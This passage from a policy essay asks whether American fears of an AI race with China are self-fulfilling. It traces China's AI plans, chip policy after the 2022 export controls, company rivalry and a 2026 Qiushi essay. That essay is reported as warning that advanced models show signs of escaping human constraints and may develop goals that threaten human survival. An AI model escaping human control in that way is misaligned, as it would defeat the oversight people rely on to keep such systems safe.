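The second link of a self-fulfilling belief, from an overestimate to a change in policy, is therefore weaker for AI than it was for the missile gap. Beliefs about China certainly changed American policy on chips, but it is hard to find a major decision that depended on an overestimate of Chinese AI. The effect on spending is harder to judge. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Scale AI and Palantir, which both won large defence contracts, warned Congress and the public about China.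 Scale AI's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI. The Pentagon would probably have bought more AI anyway as the technology improved, and nobody has separated the effect of the warnings from that of better technology.

### Would the companies race anyway?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, argue that the race to AGI is really between American companies, which use China to justify it. Those companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars. Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI, while Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing.

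Companies can also share Aschenbrenner's fear of falling behind for reasons unrelated to China. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic presentation to investors predicting that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A company that believes this has to hurry even if none of its competitors are Chinese.

The dispute over the May 2026 order also suggests that company interests mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the voluntary review, while the heads of xAI and Meta reportedly lobbied against it. Fear of China alone can't explain this split, because all four companies faced the same competition from China. They may have sincerely disagreed about the danger of AI, or expected a review to affect their businesses differently.

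Chinese companies put real pressure on American ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the success of Chinese open models led OpenAI and others to change their policies on releasing models. But the American companies were responding to products they could download and test rather than to a forecast.

Commercial rivalry explains the speed of American AI development better than competition with China does, since the leading companies would still compete for customers, staff and investors if China had no AI industry. The China argument probably has more effect on how the government responds. It helps companies get electricity and data centres, and it gives officials a reason not to slow them down. If so, a more accurate view of China would not end the race between American companies, but it would remove one of their main arguments against regulation.

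## What China has done and how far it was reacting

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many American warnings about Chinese AI start from this plan. The third link of a self-fulfilling belief is a counter-response, so it matters whether American actions prompted the plan and what Chinese leaders have done since. A Chinese action should count as a reaction only if an American step led Chinese leaders to change a date, a budget or a target. A programme that continues on an earlier course does not count, even if officials mention America when they defend it.

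The plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), supports both readings. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and noted that the major developed countries were already treating it as a matter of national security. But it also wanted AI to revive economic growth, help care for an ageing population, improve courts and hospitals, and keep society stable. Its main numerical targets were for the output of the core AI industry: 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

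### AlphaGo and the White House reports

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in China. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018) reports that two professors who advised on the 2017 plan called the win a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. In April, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for command decisions. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, peaked just after the match and jumped again in October, when the Obama administration released the first of three reports on AI.

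Allen and Kania (2017), in *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future*, accused China of "copying America's homework". Elsa Kania, a defence analyst who helped translate China's AI plan, said in *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* that the American reports were "seemingly the impetus" for the plan.

The dates fit a reaction to the American reports better than a reaction to AlphaGo. In July 2016, four months after the AlphaGo match, the Chinese government announced fifteen scientific "megaprojects" to run until 2030, none of them on AI. It added AI in February 2017, four months after the first American report. The delay may only reflect slow bureaucracy, but if AlphaGo had alarmed the leadership as much as people later said, AI would have been an obvious addition to the July list.

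AlphaGo's later win over the Chinese champion Ke Jie can't have started the policy, though a popular version of the story, told by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, treats it as the Sputnik moment. The match took place in May 2017, three months after AI became a megaproject and less than two months before the State Council finished its plan.

AlphaGo is also a poor example of an American build-up, because a company made it and anyone could watch it play. A government that invests after seeing what a technology can do is responding to the technology, and might have invested even if the program had been Japanese.

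### Older industrial aims

China had been trying to reduce its dependence on foreign technology for at least a decade. In 2006 the State Council issued a fifteen-year science plan with an estimated 500 billion yuan of research funding and sixteen megaprojects, including one for making chips. "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan from May 2015, had similar aims. "Internet Plus", a July 2015 policy for spreading internet technology through the economy, included AI as its eleventh item, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*.

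China released its first national plan devoted to AI in May 2016. Although this was two months after AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the plan's opening says that it implements the 2015 policy. *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, CSET's translation, covers smart homes, self-driving cars, drones and wearable devices, and mentions neither AlphaGo nor the United States.

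Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, note that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the state set targets. Ding adds that more Chinese AI companies were founded from 2014 to 2016 than in all earlier years. Local governments also moved early. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan.

AI rose from the eleventh item in one Chinese policy to a national plan of its own in two years, and older industrial aims don't explain that speed. AlphaGo and the American reports probably sped up AI's rise within an industrial policy that already existed. Ding thinks it's reasonable to believe that American strategy partly inspired the plan, but warns that this belief may be "mirror-imaging", the assumption that Chinese leaders interpret events as Americans would.

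### A Chinese overestimate

Some Chinese officials may have overestimated American plans for AI, much as Americans overestimated Soviet missiles. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019), Kania recalls that Chinese readers took the Obama reports as a sign that the United States was about to launch a major national AI strategy. No such strategy was imminent, and the Trump administration, which took office three months after the first report, did little with the reports. The AI order Trump signed in February 2019 contained no new funding.

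The Chinese plan then alarmed Americans. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017, the year the plan appeared. Congress set up its commission on AI in 2018, and the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025. China had acted on its expectation of an American national strategy, and the United States eventually adopted one.

This resembles a self-fulfilling belief in which China made the first mistake, but the evidence for that mistake is thin because it comes from foreign analysts rather than Chinese records. The last step, from the Chinese plan to the American one, is also doubtful because ChatGPT appeared between the two, and an American government would surely have wanted an AI policy after that whatever China had done.

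### What China has pursued since

The State Council's most important recent AI policy, "AI+", dates from August 2025 and is mostly about getting people to use the technology. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 (CSET, *Opinions of the State Council*, 2025). China could meet those targets with models well behind the best American ones, provided they were cheap and good enough. According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, the policy stops short of pursuing AGI, but its emphasis on basic capabilities suggests wider ambitions.

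The state also invests directly. By early 2018, funds run by local governments and state-owned companies had put more than $1 billion into Chinese start-ups and were shifting towards AI and healthcare. Private companies could spend far more. Alibaba alone announced $15 billion for AI-related research in October 2017.

Some of these companies now have aims that the government's plans don't mention. Amadori and colleagues cite Alibaba's chief executive as saying that AGI had become the company's primary objective, and count Alibaba among the companies seeking superintelligence. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese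 companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

### Is Beijing racing to superintelligence?

In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argued that China did not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if the American story of a race gained acceptance. The paper cited as evidence that China had not imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls used in the nuclear arms race, and did not talk or behave, "at any rate in public", like a country trying to reach superintelligence first.

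The openness of Chinese models supports this view. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese commentary, lists leading open-weight models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu. A government that expected the best model to bring lasting dominance probably wouldn't let its companies give their best models away. But releasing weights also makes sense for companies that are behind, want customers and lack the chips to serve them. These companies might stop if they took the lead.

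The case that China is racing, or soon will be, rests partly on what its companies want and partly on what its government could do. China's leaders wrote in 2017 of "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology", so they are unlikely to be indifferent to a technology that might decide the balance of power. The state can also redirect companies quickly, so its present restraint is weak evidence of what it would do if superintelligence seemed close. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* itself cites an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

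China's shortage of compute makes its intentions harder to judge, because a country with far fewer chips than its rival might be racing as fast as it can and still seem to be in no hurry. How China uses its chips would be better evidence. A government set on reaching superintelligence first would probably concentrate them in one or two laboratories and restrict what they published. Instead, at least three Chinese companies are training large models separately and publishing the weights. This is evidence against a central state project, but not against a commercial race like the one between American companies.

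China could have a secret superintelligence project. Its public plans show what its leaders want officials, companies and foreigners to read, and outsiders can't see records of their private discussions. Soviet weapons officials spoke candidly to American researchers only as the Soviet Union collapsed. A secret laboratory large enough to overtake the American companies would need many chips and a lot of electricity, which would be hard to hide completely, but the decision to build one would leave no public trace at first. The public evidence therefore suggests that Beijing is not racing to superintelligence, though it can't show how long that will remain true.

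### Chips before and after October 2022

The American export controls of October 2022 are a better test of Chinese reactions, because they had a clear date and obviously harmed Chinese AI companies. If China was reacting, its chip spending and output should have risen above their earlier trend.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | China's science plan includes a megaproject for making chips |
| 2014 | A new chip policy sets up a national investment fund, with a first round of about 139 billion yuan |
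| October 2017 | The science ministry announces a project to build AI chips |
| October 2018 | Huawei announces its Ascend AI chips |
| May 2019 | The United States restricts sales to Huawei |
| October 2019 | The fund's second round: about 204 billion yuan |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China |
| May 2024 | The fund's third round: 344 billion yuan |

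China wanted its own AI chips long before 2022. The 2017 project named an Nvidia chip, the M40, as its benchmark and aimed to beat the chip's performance and energy efficiency twentyfold by 2021. China was responding to an American company's product rather than to American policy. The State Council also listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses in its 2017 national AI plan.

The fund grew somewhat faster after the controls. Its second round was 47 per cent larger than its first. At the same growth rate, the third would have been about 300 billion yuan, and it was actually roughly 15 per cent larger than that. This comparison probably understates the reaction, because the second round came five months after the restrictions on Huawei and may have been partly a response to them. The fund is also only one source of Chinese chip finance.

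China's chip output is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will make almost twice as many AI chips in 2026 as in 2025, whereas in 2019 Kania said that China had "poured a lot of money into that industry without a lot of results". But ChatGPT came out a month after the controls took effect, and demand for AI chips then rose sharply worldwide. Huawei would have had reason to make more of them even if Nvidia had remained free to sell in China.

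The export controls probably mattered most by giving Huawei customers. Chinese developers had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker software while they could buy Nvidia's best chips, and the controls took that option away. The effect seems to have lasted even after the United States let Nvidia resume some sales in the summer of 2025, when Chinese officials urged companies not to buy the chips. The officials may have wanted self-sufficiency all along and been continuing an existing policy, or they may have been reacting to the controls, having concluded that Washington could cut off the supply again.

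Chips are the clearest example of China reacting to the United States in AI. China would have built its own chips anyway, but American export controls probably made it do so with more urgency and more money. The controls exploited China's real dependence on imports, which gave it a stronger reason to end that dependence. This is a security dilemma but not a self-fulfilling false belief, because the controls need not have rested on an overestimate of the threat.

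### The *Qiushi* warning

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* by Qing Yuan (2026). Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differed from what humans expected and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

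Some readers took the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. But the passage was not a mistake, because the journal's website ran it again eleven days later in *Qiushi*'s *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). Official media had already discussed the subject in January, when the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published Peng and Zeng (2026), *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence*, a conversation between one of its commentators and an AI safety researcher.

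The essay does not call for a slowdown. A companion piece, *Qiushi*'s *Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), proposes laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, while leaving industry room to experiment. The government was moving in the same direction. According to ifeng, China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

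These measures don't look like preparations for a reckless race, but they are compatible with fast development. The essay's timing is also a reason for caution, because it appeared three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, when Beijing had an interest in presenting itself as a responsible partner. Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, but China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

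American forecasts of an AI race circulate in China, though the two examples here are commentary rather than policy. In *Human Existential Risk and Frontier AI Research*, a column on a Chinese finance website, Yu (2026) summarised Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" for general readers, including its prediction of a technological contest between states. Zhou cited the Stargate data-centre project as an attempt by the United States to consolidate its advantage.

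In the more official *Qiushi* essay, Qing Yuan complained that "individual countries" had imposed repeated rounds of export controls and formed exclusive clubs, and said this had eroded trust between the major powers and obstructed cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The complaint was about what Washington had done to China's chip supply, not about American predictions that China would build superintelligence first. If American ideas about superintelligence have influenced the Party's journal, the clearest sign so far is that it has published fears of losing control of the technology.
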